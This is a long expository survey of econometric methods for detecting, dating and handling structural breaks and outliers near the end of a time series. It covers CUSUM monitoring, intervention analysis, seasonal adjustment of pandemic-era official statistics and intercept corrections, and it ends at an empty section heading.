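A forecaster who updates a model every month will be tempted to rerun the test each time. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) showed in *Monitoring Structural Change* that rerunning ordinary tests this way eventually produces a false alarm with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of $t$ independent errors, divided by $\sqrt{t}$, has the same spread at every $t$, but as $t$ grows it keeps making rare excursions whose peaks grow like $\sqrt{2\ln\ln t}$. These peaks eventually exceed any fixed critical value, including 1.96.

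The remedy is a critical value that rises over time. Chu and colleagues proposed two procedures. In the fluctuation procedure, the analyst re-estimates the coefficients as data arrive and watches how far they move. In the CUSUM procedure, the analyst fits the model to $T$ historical observations that are assumed to be stable, and then adds up the scaled one-step forecast errors $w_i$ from date $T+1$ onwards. The alarm goes off at the first date $t$ when

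$$\left|\sum_{i=T+1}^{t} w_i\right| > \hat\sigma\sqrt{t\left(\ln\frac{t}{T}-\ln\alpha^2\right)}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated noise and $\alpha$ is the chosen probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

That protection makes the procedure slow. With 200 historical observations and $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the threshold starts at about 35 standard deviations of noise. A one-off shock of ten standard deviations adds only ten to the sum, so it would normally raise no alarm. A lasting shift of ten standard deviations would raise one in about four months, and a lasting shift of one standard deviation would take several years. The delay is longer for shifts that occur later in the monitoring period, because the threshold keeps rising and the sum has accumulated more noise.

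Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) monitored for structural change using estimates from a moving window of recent data. In their simulations, this method compared favourably with the fluctuation procedure when the change came late.

For brief shocks, *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* uses a simpler rule from work on stock returns, which raises an alarm if the largest value in the monitoring period exceeds the largest in the historical period. In a stable series, the overall maximum is equally likely to fall on any date. With 76 historical quarters and four of monitoring, the chance of a false alarm is therefore 4/80, or 5 percent. After eight quarters of monitoring it is 8/84, or 9.5 percent, so the forecaster must decide in advance when to stop. In the noisiest simulations of a disruption on the last date, the rule detected it 61 percent of the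 time. The end-of-sample test detected it 67 percent of the time, but that test requires the analyst to know the date of the disruption.

### Adding up errors from the end

An ordinary CUSUM adds up one-step forecast errors from the start of the sample. The errors before a break average zero and carry no information about it, so the sum already contains a lot of noise when the break occurs. *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (Otto and Breitung, 2021) starts the sum at the last date instead, so the informative errors after the break are added first.

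Suppose the mean of a series of 100 observations shifts by three standard deviations for the last five. This adds nearly 15 to the sum of the errors, or about 12 once the shift has inflated the estimate of the noise. The forward test will usually miss the shift, because its sum also includes the 95 earlier errors, whose total has a standard deviation of almost 10, and its threshold at the end of the sample is about 28. The backward test will usually catch it, because noise in the sum of the last five errors has a standard deviation of only about 2.2, and the threshold for that sum is 10.4.

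The test is still designed to detect lasting shifts. A single abnormal value on the last of 100 dates would have to be more than 30 standard deviations from its expected value to trigger the test, because it also inflates the noise estimate.

Otto and Breitung simulated series of 200 observations in which the mean shifted by 0.8 standard deviations. When the break came 90 percent of the way through the sample, the backward test rejected stability in 56 percent of the series and the forward test in 6 percent. A test using the largest Wald statistic, with the usual 15 percent trimming, rejected it in 47 percent. When the break came 10 percent of the way through, the forward test did better, with 74 percent against 54 percent for the backward test, but a forecaster concerned mainly with the latest data can accept that.

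In monitoring, the backward sum has a new starting point whenever a new observation arrives. Otto and Breitung's stacked backward CUSUM therefore recomputes all the backward sums at every date and uses a higher threshold, because there are more chances to cross it. The table shows its average detection delay for the same shift of 0.8 standard deviations, after 200 historical observations.

| Stable observations before the break, after monitoring starts | Delay, stacked backward CUSUM | Delay, Chu and colleagues' CUSUM |
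|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 70 |
| 200 | 34 | 80 |
| 600 | 57 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 137 |

Some of the stacked test's advantage comes from its higher false alarm rate, which was 3.8 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the other test. Even the shorter delays are long for a forecaster, since 28 monthly observations take more than two years to collect.

Detection is easier with daily data. Otto and Breitung applied both procedures to new COVID-19 infections in the United States in 2020, using about six weeks of data after each peak as the stable history. Both signalled the new waves around the end of June and the end of September, the backward version 2 to 16 days before the other.

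### Dating a late break

Once a test has rejected stability, the forecaster wants to know when the change began, because that determines which observations belong to the new regime. The usual estimator, maximum likelihood, picks the split that minimizes the sum of squared residuals across the two segments. It works well for breaks in mid-sample, but when the break is near the end, the second segment has so few observations that noise can strongly affect its estimated mean, and a split elsewhere in the series often fits better by chance than the true one.

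Otto and Breitung instead divide each backward sum by the square root of the number of errors in it, which puts long and short sums on the same scale. They then choose the date with the largest result. They compared the two estimators on series of 100 observations, again with a shift of 0.8 standard deviations. Bias and root mean squared error are fractions of the sample, so a bias of −0.10 means the estimated date is ten observations too early on average.

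| True break date | Bias, backward | Bias, maximum likelihood | Root mean squared error, backward | Root mean squared error, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of sample | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 80% | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 95% | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 99% | −0.20 | −0.44 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

For a break at 95 percent of the sample, the backward estimator is clearly better, but its typical error is 24 observations when only about five follow the break. A forecaster who re-estimated the model from the estimated break date would often be using mostly data from the old regime. Doubling the length of the series to 200, with the break still at 95 percent, reduces the backward estimator's bias to −0.05 of the sample and its root mean squared error to 0.17 of the sample, or 34 observations.

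### What a rejection leaves open

None of these tests can show whether a change will last. With only one late observation, shocks of every shape look the same, as they do in Chow's test.

With more observations, a one-off shock and a lasting break leave different patterns of residuals, but the test statistics can still be equal. Suppose there are four late observations. A one-off fall of 20 followed by an immediate recovery leaves residuals of −20, 0, 0 and 0, and a lasting fall of 10 leaves −10 four times. The sum of squares is 400 in both cases, so the end-of-sample test gives the same result. A CUSUM over the same four dates can't distinguish the one-off fall of 20 from a lasting fall of 5, because the residuals add up to −20 in both cases. To tell which has happened, a forecaster must compare the late observations with one another.

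## Shocks as terms in the model, from 1972 to the seasonal adjustment of pandemic data

Forecasters often don't need a test to know when a strike, a new law or a lockdown began. They need to measure its effect and stop it from distorting their other estimates. Since the 1970s, statisticians have handled such events by giving each one its own term in the model.

### From Fox to intervention analysis

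Fox's 1972 paper separated additive from innovational outliers. According to Watson, Tight, Clark and colleagues (1991), who reviewed outlier methods for use on traffic counts, Fox seems to have been the first to consider outliers in time series. Fox assumed an autoregression with normal errors and compared the estimated error at a suspect date with its standard error. The distinction affects how an analyst should estimate the model, because an additive outlier distorts estimates of the series' dynamics, while an innovational outlier, however extreme, is good evidence about them.

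Box and Tiao (1975) studied the effects of known events, which they called interventions. Their approach splits the observed series into ARIMA noise and an effect $z_t$ that follows a difference equation, for example

$$z_t=\delta z_{t-1}+\omega x_t$$

The input $x_t$ is either a pulse, which equals one only on the date of the event, or a step, which equals one from that date onwards. If $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, a pulse has a temporary effect and a step has an effect that builds up gradually. For example, if $\omega$ is −6 and $\delta$ is 0.7, the effect of a step is −6, −10.2 and −13.1 in the first three periods and settles at −20. If $\delta$ is zero, a step produces an ordinary level shift. Box and Tiao applied the method to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index.

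The step with a gradual response is useful for laws and policies, whose effects often build up over time. At the forecast origin, it adds another possibility that the forecaster can't rule out. After a single observation of −6, the eventual effect could be 0, −6 or −20, so the forecaster has to take $\delta$ from similar past events or wait for more data.

### Searching for shocks of unknown date and shape

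Intervention analysis assumes that the analyst knows the date and form of every disruption. Chen and Liu extended it in 1993 to cases where the analyst knows neither. They write the observed series as a sum of $m$ shock terms plus an undisturbed ARIMA process $N_t$:

$$y_t=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_j\,L_j(B)\,I_t(t_j)+N_t$$

Here $I_t(t_j)$ is an impulse dummy for date $t_j$, $\omega_j$ is the size of the shock, and $L_j(B)$ spreads the impulse over later dates to give one of the four standard shapes. ($B$ is the operator that moves a series back by one period.)

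The analyst finds the shocks by fitting an ARIMA model and examining its residuals $e_t$, in which each shape of shock leaves a different pattern. Suppose the model is an autoregression in which half of any gap from the mean carries over to the next period. After an additive outlier of −20, the model predicts a value 10 below the mean, but the series has returned to its mean, so the next residual is +10. After a level shift of −20, the series stays 20 below the old mean while the model keeps predicting 10 below it, so every later residual is −10.

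If $x_t$ is the trace of a shock of size one at date $t_1$, regressing the residuals on it gives the estimated size and a test statistic:

$$\hat\omega=\frac{\sum_{t\ge t_1}e_t x_t}{\sum_{t\ge t_1}x_t^2},\qquad \tau=\frac{\hat\omega}{\hat\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_{t\ge t_1}x_t^2}$$

The table applies these formulas to an additive outlier of −20 when the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 5. For simplicity, it leaves out the ordinary errors themselves.

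| Shape tested | Trace in the residuals | $\tau$ at the shock date | $\tau$ one period later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 1, −0.5, 0, 0 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| Innovational outlier | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Transitory change, $\delta=0.7$ | 1, 0.2, 0.14, 0.10 | −4.0 | −3.5 |
| Level shift | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −4.0 | −2.7 |

The procedure chooses the shape with the largest statistic in absolute value. After one more observation, it chooses the correct shape, but that shape's statistic is only slightly larger than the innovational outlier's, and ordinary noise would reverse their order about 15 percent of the time.

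A series with several shocks is harder, because one shock can hide another. If 100 residuals have a standard deviation of 5 and one of them is 100, the estimated standard deviation rises to about 11, and a second shock of 20 scores 1.8 instead of 4. Chen and Liu therefore consider estimates of the noise that resist outliers, such as 1.483 times the median absolute deviation from the median residual, which one enormous value hardly moves. Their full procedure has three stages:

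1. Fit the model and compute the four statistics at every date. If the largest exceeds a chosen threshold, record that shock, remove its effect and search again. When the search finds no more, refit the model to the cleaned series and repeat.
2. Estimate the sizes of all the recorded shocks together in one regression and drop any that fall below the threshold. Then re-estimate the model on the newly cleaned series, and continue until the estimates settle.
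3. Go back to the original series and repeat the detection with the cleaner parameter estimates from the second stage.

Analysts estimate the shocks jointly in one regression because the effects of shocks on neighbouring dates overlap in the residuals. If they estimate the shocks one at a time, the estimated sizes depend on which shock they estimate first, which is a serious problem when a disruption lasts several months.

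### An impulse dummy deletes its date

Suppose a model with coefficients $\beta$ gives a fitted value $f_t(\beta)$ at each date, and the analyst adds an impulse dummy with coefficient $\omega$ for date $s$. Least squares then minimizes

$$\sum_{t\ne s}\bigl(y_t-f_t(\beta)\bigr)^2+\bigl(y_s-f_s(\beta)-\omega\bigr)^2$$

For any $\beta$, setting $\omega=y_s-f_s(\beta)$ makes the last term zero. The other coefficients are therefore the same as if the analyst had deleted date $s$, as with the dummy in Chow's test. The estimated $\omega$ is the gap between the actual value and the value the model predicts from the other dates.

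In a regression with ARIMA errors, using a dummy for an additive outlier is equivalent to treating the observation as missing. Chen and Liu show that the cleaned value is interpolated from the observations on both sides, without using the recorded value. At the forecast origin there are no later observations, so the cleaned value is the forecast from the previous date, and the most recent observation has no influence on the forecast.

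Deletion protects the coefficients from a freak value, but each dummy uses up an observation, and a separate dummy for every month of a long disruption removes the whole episode. Deletion also removes the shock from the estimated noise. With 99 errors that have a standard deviation of 5 and one shock of 50, a model without a dummy gives 95 percent prediction intervals of about ±14, and a model with a dummy for the shock gives about ±10. The narrower interval is right only if nothing similar can happen again during the forecast period.

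The dummy has a different drawback if the analyst puts it directly into an autoregression, where the regressors are past values of the series. It removes the equation for date $s$, but $y_s$ is still the regressor in the equation for the following date. Suppose the true carry-over is 0.7, the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the series of 100 observations contains one additive outlier of −20. In the equation after the outlier, the regressor is −20 and the outcome is near zero. That one equation lowers the estimated carry-over from 0.7 to about 0.23. To remove the observation completely, the analyst needs a second dummy for the following date.

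If the same fall was an innovational outlier, the next value is about −14, as a carry-over of 0.7 implies. The equation for that value is the most informative observation in the sample, and keeping it reduces the standard error of the estimated carry-over from about 0.07 to about 0.04.

### Why an untreated shock leaks into seasonal adjustment

Official statisticians have used shock terms on a much larger scale than forecasters have, because they publish thousands of seasonally adjusted series. Seasonal adjustment splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern, calendar effects such as Easter, and an irregular remainder, then removes the seasonal and calendar parts. X-13ARIMA-SEATS does this in two steps. It first fits a regression with ARIMA errors to estimate calendar effects and outliers, and uses the model to extend the series with forecasts. Then it separates the trend from the seasonal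 pattern, usually with X-11, a sequence of moving averages.

Moving averages spread a one-off shock into the seasonal estimates for other years. Suppose a series has a trend of 100 and every April is normally 10 points lower. In April 2020 a lockdown takes off another 30 points, so the recorded value is 60. If the program averages April's gap from trend over three years (−10, −10 and −40), it estimates the April effect as −20. The adjusted figure for April 2020 is then 80, when it should be 70. The program also revises the adjusted figures for the two earlier Aprils from 100 to 110. If it carries the same factor forward, a normal April 2021 will look 10 points too high.

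The trend is vulnerable in the same way. A centred five-month average spreads the 30-point fall evenly from February to June, lowering the trend by six points in each month. February then appears to be six points above its trend, and some of that difference can enter February's seasonal factor.

If the first step includes an additive outlier, the program estimates the extra fall at 30 points, removes it before averaging, and restores it afterwards. The April effect stays at −10, and the adjusted figure is correctly 70. The analyst's choice of shape determines where the fall reappears, because X-13 assigns additive outliers and transitory changes to the irregular remainder, and level shifts to the trend.

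In practice, X-11 uses more years and unequal weights. *Probabilistic Seasonality* (Saad and Walker, 2026) notes that large outliers can affect the adjustment for up to five years. *Reasonable Seasonals?*, a March 2021 post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, warned that such "seasonal echoes" of spring 2020 might lead official figures to modestly overstate changes in US payroll employment between March and July.

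### What statistical offices did in 2020

Eurostat issued its guidance on 26 March 2020, before most offices had any data from the crisis. For the first abnormal points, it recommended additive outliers, which offices would reclassify later, and ruled out seasonal outliers because they would imply an outbreak of similar size at the same time every year. Eurostat preferred that analysts choose the outliers using both statistical criteria and economic information, but it accepted fully automatic detection. It also suggested forecasting each series from pre-crisis data and using the forecast error to help choose the outlier type. Eurostat warned users to expect significant revisions for many quarters.

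Ireland's Central Statistics Office followed this advice closely. *Seasonal adjustment of Irish official statistics during the COVID-19 crisis* (Foley, 2021) describes the routine. For each series that ended in March 2020, statisticians tested for an additive outlier at the last date, and repeated the test at each new endpoint. When the next figure arrived, they retested the previous endpoint as a level shift or a transitory change. They accepted a term if its t-statistic exceeded about 2 in absolute value, whereas automatic detection usually requires nearly 4. The lower threshold makes sense because they knew when the lockdowns had begun and did not have to search for the date.

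The table lists the terms in four Irish series by late 2020, with t-statistics in brackets.

| Series | Level shifts | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food services | March (−27.8), April (−40.6), June (12.1), July (24.7), August (8.2) | Additive outlier, October (−23.6) |
| Retail trade | April (−17.6), May (8.2), June (11.7) | None |
| Construction (quarterly) | None | Transitory change, second quarter (−9.4) |
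| New private cars | March (−3.4), April (−10.3) | Curved ramp, May to September (15.4); additive outlier, November (−4.2) |

The only additive outliers left are on the last date of their series. The statisticians had replaced the others, mostly with sequences of level shifts, so the additive outlier was a placeholder that usually turned out to have the wrong shape for these series.

Reclassification also required judgment. Foley explains that either a transitory change in the second quarter alone, or a level shift in the second quarter and an additive outlier in the third, could describe the construction figures. The statisticians chose the first because it was simpler and fitted what else they knew about the industry, and planned to review it when the fourth quarter's data arrived. The hospitality model has six shock terms for the eight months from March to October, which leaves only two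 months' worth of information for estimating anything else.

New Zealand's statistics agency, Stats NZ, found that X-13 put too much of the pandemic disruption into the trend and seasonal components if the disruption was left untreated. Its statement, carried in Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*, describes the June 2020 quarter as an abrupt shock that should not alter historical seasonal patterns. The agency used additive outliers to keep the shock in the irregular component. Stats NZ's *Update To Seasonal Adjustment Methodology For Business Financial Data* later announced changes for December 2024, partly to account better for the pandemic.

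*Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS* (Monsell, 2021) describes an additional problem at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Agencies usually assume that seasonal effects are proportional to the level of a series. If a series normally stands at 100 and rises by 10 percent every January, seasonal adjustment subtracts about 10 points. If a crisis triples the series, the adjustment subtracts about 30, even if the seasonal swing hasn't grown. BLS researchers simulated a lasting increase of 20 million in US unemployment from March 2019. With proportional effects, the adjusted figures differed from the raw ones by 1 to 2 million, compared with a median difference of 400,000 over the previous ten years.

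Weekly claims for unemployment insurance rose to more than 6 million, compared with a previous record of about 750,000. The proportional seasonal adjustment understated the peak in late March and overstated claims afterwards. In August 2020, BLS provided new factors that subtract a fixed amount instead. No outlier type would have solved this problem, because it came from how the program combined the seasonal pattern with the level of claims.

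For its monthly labour force survey, BLS tested for an additive outlier in each new month, also with a threshold of 2. The survey supplies 163 seasonally adjusted series, so a round of tests at that threshold would produce about eight false alarms even if nothing had happened. These false alarms hardly mattered in April 2020, but in early 2021 BLS raised the threshold to 3.32 to avoid flagging too many observations as the economy reopened. At the higher threshold, only about one round in seven would produce a false alarm. In their annual review, BLS statisticians also looked for simpler sets of outliers and used level shifts and transitory changes mainly for the first months of the pandemic.

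### How long to wait before calling a change permanent

Whiting and Zhang (2020), in *Seasonal adjustment throughout periods of significant disruption and uncertainty*, set out principles for the Australian Bureau of Statistics. They count a change in level as structural if it lasts at least three periods, and a change in the seasonal pattern as structural if it lasts at least three years. The seasonal threshold is much longer because each calendar month supplies only one observation a year. For the first two years of a pandemic, they therefore assume by default that the seasonal pattern has not changed significantly, even though lockdowns might well have weakened seasonal effects such as the December peak in retail sales.

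If statisticians insert a break that turns out to be temporary, they must remove it later, and some published figures move one way and then back. If they wait too long to insert a lasting one, the adjusted series stays volatile for longer and more figures eventually need revising.

These revisions also affect other statistics. Ruggeri Cannata points out in *The Eurostat business cycle clock and the pandemics* that Eurostat's indicator of recessions and recoveries uses seasonally adjusted industrial production, so the type of outlier that statisticians choose for the last few months can influence when the indicator signals a turning point.

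### How the treatments performed

There is less evidence on Eurostat's advice than its wide use suggests. Abeln and Jacobs (2022), in *COVID-19 and Seasonal Adjustment*, compared three methods with their default settings. They adjusted Dutch GDP with X-13 and with CAMPLET, their own method, which never revises past figures. For X-13, they ended the series in the first, second and third quarters of 2020 in turn to see how the adjusted values changed. They also adjusted weekly US unemployment claims from 1967 to January 2021 with CAMPLET and STL, a smoothing method that automatically gives less weight to observations with large irregular components.

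For Dutch GDP, both methods put the adjusted figure for the second quarter of 2020 above the recorded one, and Abeln and Jacobs concluded that each method needed a special outlier treatment. The gap is weak evidence for that conclusion, because second quarters normally have a seasonal effect, so the two figures should differ anyway. An earlier version of the paper, *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment* (2021), described the adjusted figure as below the recorded one. The differences between the methods were small.

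The contrast is clearer in the claims data. STL attributed almost none of the spike to the season, so its adjusted series matched the recorded spike almost exactly. CAMPLET's adjusted series was too low during the crisis because the method treated part of the surge as a new seasonal pattern. CAMPLET divides each unexpected movement between the seasonal and non-seasonal parts as soon as it arrives and does not revise the split later. This suits users who dislike revisions, but it also means that early mistakes are never corrected.

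Abeln and Jacobs also predicted that later revisions of X-13 and STL figures would make the crisis look less deep, because the methods would move part of its effect from the outlier terms into the trend and seasonal components. Saad and Walker have since studied the timing of such revisions. They ran X-13 with automatic outlier detection on eight monthly US series, adding one observation at a time. After each run they recorded the estimated seasonal effect for the month of the shock, which was April 2020 for seven of the series and May 2020 for business inventories.

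At first the outlier terms largely kept the shock out of the seasonal factors. For payroll employment, industrial production and retail sales, they absorbed effects of about 15 to 20 percent, and the seasonal factor for the shock month stayed within about 0.1 percent of the previous year's. Large revisions came later, peaking after 37 months for payroll employment and housing starts, after 33 months for retail sales, and after at least ten months for every series except durable goods orders. Most of the peaks were above the 95th percentile of revisions before the pandemic.

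Outlier terms kept the shock out of the seasonal factors at first, but not permanently. It is unclear how much of the later revision was error, because some seasonal patterns may really have changed after 2020, which would make the revisions improvements. Saad and Walker tested the automatic procedure, which Eurostat considered acceptable but not ideal. Statisticians who fixed the outliers by hand may have had smaller revisions.

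Real data can't settle this, because nobody observes the true seasonal pattern. Abeln and Jacobs call for simulations in which the researcher knows it. Saad and Walker ran one, modelled on airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960, to compare X-13 with a more flexible method of their own. X-13 recovered the seasonal component better when the pattern was moderately clear, and their method was more accurate at ten of twelve forecast horizons in the longest samples. But the simulated series grow steadily with widening seasonal swings, so they provide little evidence about how to treat a collapse in the last month.

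### Treating outliers as random

Dummies also hide uncertainty. Once an analyst treats the last observation as an additive outlier, the software calculates the trend as if that classification were certainly correct. Roy and McElroy (2024), in *Modeling Extreme Events in Time Series and Their Impact on Seasonal Adjustment*, avoid having to make this decision by including additive outliers and level shifts in the model as random components that are active at every date. These components have heavy-tailed distributions, so they are usually close to zero but occasionally very large. The analyst doesn't need to specify when the extreme events happened or which type they were.

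The heavy tails are essential because they make one huge shock more plausible than two large ones. Suppose a series falls by 20 on its last date, and the fall could come from an outlier, a level shift or some of each. If both components were normal with equal variances, the most probable split would be 10 and 10. If both had Cauchy distributions (an extreme case of heavy tails) with a scale of 1, a split of 20 and 0 would be about 25 times as likely as 10 and 10. The estimated trend then has two likely values, one at the old level and one 20 points lower, and its uncertainty band covers both, whereas an analyst using a dummy would report only one of them.

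The probability of each value depends on how common the analyst assumes outliers and level shifts to be, and the final observation doesn't contain enough information to correct a bad assumption. As more months of data arrive, the probabilities update without anyone having to reclassify the shock. Roy and McElroy applied the method to monthly retail sales during the pandemic. The method also estimates the trend that sales would have followed without the extreme event, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

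Saad and Walker address a related problem, how to tell users how much a newly published adjustment is likely to change. Their method simulates 1,000 possible paths for the next six months and calculates how much each would revise the seasonal effect for the shock month. In the month of the shock, the range of revisions was unusually wide by pre-pandemic standards for four of the eight series. Three months later it was unusually wide for all eight, and the median width was about eight times normal.

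Even these ranges were too narrow at the very end of the series. A 90 percent range should contain about seven of eight actual revisions. The ranges calculated in the month of the shock contained only two. One month later they contained five, and after three months they contained seven.

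## Correcting forecasts after a suspected break, 1971 to 2019

Forecasters can't wait for statistical agencies to reclassify a shock, so since at least the 1970s many have responded to recent misses by adding an adjustment to the model's forecast. In 1971 the American economist Lawrence Klein described how he used these "add factors", basing them on recent forecast errors. They had a poor reputation. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that economists in the 1960s also called them "ad hoc factors" and "con adjustments", and suspect that this discouraged serious study. Hendry once challenged a forecaster at a Federal Reserve meeting to explain why anyone would adjust a good model's forecasts.

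Hendry changed his mind about adjusting model forecasts after advising a British parliamentary committee on economic forecasting in 1991. Hendry and Clements (1994), in *On a Theory of Intercept Corrections in Macroeconometric Forecasting*, then set out a theory of why these adjustments, now known as intercept corrections, help. A model that describes the past well may still need adjusting because the mean it returns to may have moved.

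### Why the last error helps

If the long-run mean drops from 100 to 80 in the autoregression with a carry-over of 0.7 and errors with a standard deviation of 5, the equation's intercept falls from 30 to 24. The series then moves gradually to its new mean, averaging 94, 89.8 and 86.9 in the first three periods.

A forecaster who keeps the old parameters expects the series to close 30 percent of its gap to 100 each period, but it now closes 30 percent of its gap to 80. The forecasts are therefore 6 too high on average, even after the series has settled at 80, when the model predicts 86.

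The latest error is $-6+\varepsilon_T$. If the forecaster adds it to the next forecast, the new error is

$$(-6+\varepsilon_{T+1})-(-6+\varepsilon_T)=\varepsilon_{T+1}-\varepsilon_T$$

The correction removes the bias but adds the noise in the last observation to the forecast. The mean squared error is 25 + 25 = 50, compared with 36 + 25 = 61 for the unadjusted forecast. If the intercept had not moved, the correction would have raised the error from 25 to 50. One period ahead, the correction reduces the mean squared error only if the intercept has moved by more than one standard deviation of the noise.

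In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) extend this result to systems of several variables and longer horizons. Adding the last error at every step removes the bias if only the intercept has changed, but it more than doubles the error variance beyond the first step. Averaging several recent errors reduces the added noise, provided they all come from after the break.

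### One date or every later date

A forecaster can apply a correction to one date or carry it forward. A correction at the forecast origin alone works like an impulse dummy. It stops the last observation from distorting the coefficients, and later forecasts are left uncorrected. If the model contains only a mean or a trend, the next forecast returns to the old path, which suits an additive outlier. In an autoregression, the next forecast starts from the observed last value, which suits an innovational outlier.

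Carrying a correction forward suits a lasting change, but the size of the correction depends on the shape of the change. The table shows how much a forecaster would need to add to the autoregression's equation if the series fell from 100 to 80 on the last date, ignoring noise.

| Shape | Next period | Following period | Corrected forecast for next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | +14 | 0 | 100 |
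| Innovational outlier | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Transitory change, $\delta=0.9$ | −4 | −3.6 | 82 |
| Level shift | −6 | −6 | 80 |
| Intercept lower by 20 | −20 | −20 | 66 |

The last error is −20 in every row, so carrying it forward is right only in the bottom row. After a level shift, carrying it forward would give a forecast of 66, which is 14 too low, while the unadjusted forecast is only 6 too high. One period later, the error is about −6, and carrying that forward works well.

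Clements and Hendry also consider corrections that shrink each period. These suit disturbances, such as the transitory change in the table, that fade more slowly than the model's dynamics imply.

### Models that adapt without a correction

Forecasters can also use a model with no mean to return to. A differenced model forecasts the change in a series and adds it to the latest value. If the series has no trend, the simplest version repeats the latest value. Once the series has settled at 80, these forecasts are right on average, even if nobody has noticed the break.

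The table compares RMSFEs for the same fall in the mean from 100 to 80, assuming the forecaster knows the old parameters exactly. Each cell gives the RMSFE one period ahead, then twelve periods ahead.

| Forecast | No break | Break one period old | Break long past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 5.0, 7.0 | 7.8, 20.9 | 7.8, 20.9 |
| Last error carried forward | 7.1, 17.9 | 7.1, 17.9 | 7.1, 17.9 |
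| Average of last four errors carried forward | 5.6, 10.8 | 7.2, 18.3 | 5.6, 10.8 |
| Last value repeated | 5.4, 9.8 | 6.9, 16.9 | 5.4, 9.8 |

Repeating the last value forecasts best after the break, and loses little accuracy at short horizons if no break occurred. Its advantage comes from the high carry-over from one period to the next. With no carry-over, it gives the same forecasts as adding the model's last error to its forecasts.

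Both methods do badly after a one-off shock. If the fall to 80 was an additive outlier, the series will return to 100, but one method forecasts 80 and the other 66, both further off than the unadjusted model's 86.

Exponential smoothing is a compromise that moves the forecast by only a fraction of each error. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, show that it is close to the best method when the mean takes a small random step every period. The right fraction depends on the size of the steps relative to the noise. If the standard deviation of the steps is a tenth of that of the noise, the fraction is about 10 percent, and a fall of 20 lowers the forecast by about 2. If the standard deviations are equal, the fraction is 62 percent and the forecast falls by about 12.

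### British wages and prices in the 1980s

Clements and Hendry compared these methods on British earnings, retail prices and unemployment. Their main model was an equilibrium-correction one, in which the variables move back towards an estimated long-run relation. They estimated the model on data up to the end of 1979, just before a recession and a change in economic policy that may have altered the relation. They then forecast from each quarter up to 1992. The table gives the results for earnings, in approximate percentages, with RMSFEs calculated from the other two figures.

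| Method | Quarters ahead | Average overprediction | Standard deviation of errors | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Last error carried forward | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Average of last four errors | 4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Differenced model | 4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Unadjusted model | 12 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Last error carried forward | 12 | 3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
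| Average of last four errors | 12 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Differenced model | 12 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

Carrying the last error forward removed nearly two-thirds of the bias in forecasts twelve quarters ahead but made them less accurate overall. The same correction failed badly for unemployment because that equation was already in differences, so a constant added to each quarter's change accumulated in the level. Clements and Hendry therefore halved the unemployment correction every quarter.

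The differenced model forecast well even though it omitted a long-run relation that was statistically significant in the estimation period. Including the relation improved the fit to past data but did not prevent forecast errors once the relation had changed.

### How much old data to use

A forecaster can also re-estimate the model using only data from after the break. This removes the bias from the old regime but leaves few observations. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some of the older data can improve forecasts.

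Suppose a series varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 10. After 95 observations the mean falls by 5, and the forecaster has five more observations. If the forecaster averages these five and the $n$ observations just before them, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is

$$\left(\frac{5n}{5+n}\right)^2+\frac{100}{5+n}$$

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as old data enter the average. The second is the variance, which shrinks.

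| Old observations included | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| 15 | 14.1 | 5 | 19.1 |
| 95 | 22.6 | 1 | 23.6 |

The forecast is most accurate when it includes three observations from before the break. They reduce the mean squared forecast error only slightly, from 120 to 116, and both figures include 100 from noise in the next observation. If the break is a fall of more than about 11, including even one old observation makes the forecast worse.

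Pesaran and Timmermann prove that, with strictly exogenous regressors, the best share of pre-break data to include is larger when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the noise increases at the break. For autoregressions, their *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that the best window also depends on whether the break raises or lowers the series' persistence.

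A window gives each observation either full weight or none. Pesaran and colleagues derive the best weights without that restriction and find that all observations within a regime should get the same weight. In the example, each of the five recent observations gets about 25 times the weight of an old one. The total falls to 11.3 because each of the 95 old observations reduces the noise a little.

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows the date and size of the break. When Pesaran and Timmermann estimated both from simulated data, the method that explicitly balanced bias against variance usually did slightly worse than simply using the data after the estimated break, because errors in those estimates outweighed the theoretical gain. For small breaks, averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths, without estimating a break date, often worked better.

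They also tested cross-validation, which chooses the estimation window that would have forecast best over the last quarter of the sample. It often performed well, but it is poorly suited to a very late break. With 100 observations and a break five from the end, 20 of the 25 trial forecasts are for dates in the old regime, so the method favours windows that forecast the old regime well.

When Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, methods that relied on estimated break dates performed poorly. The largest improvements over equal weights came from weights that averaged over all possible break dates.

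### Testing whether a break matters for the forecast

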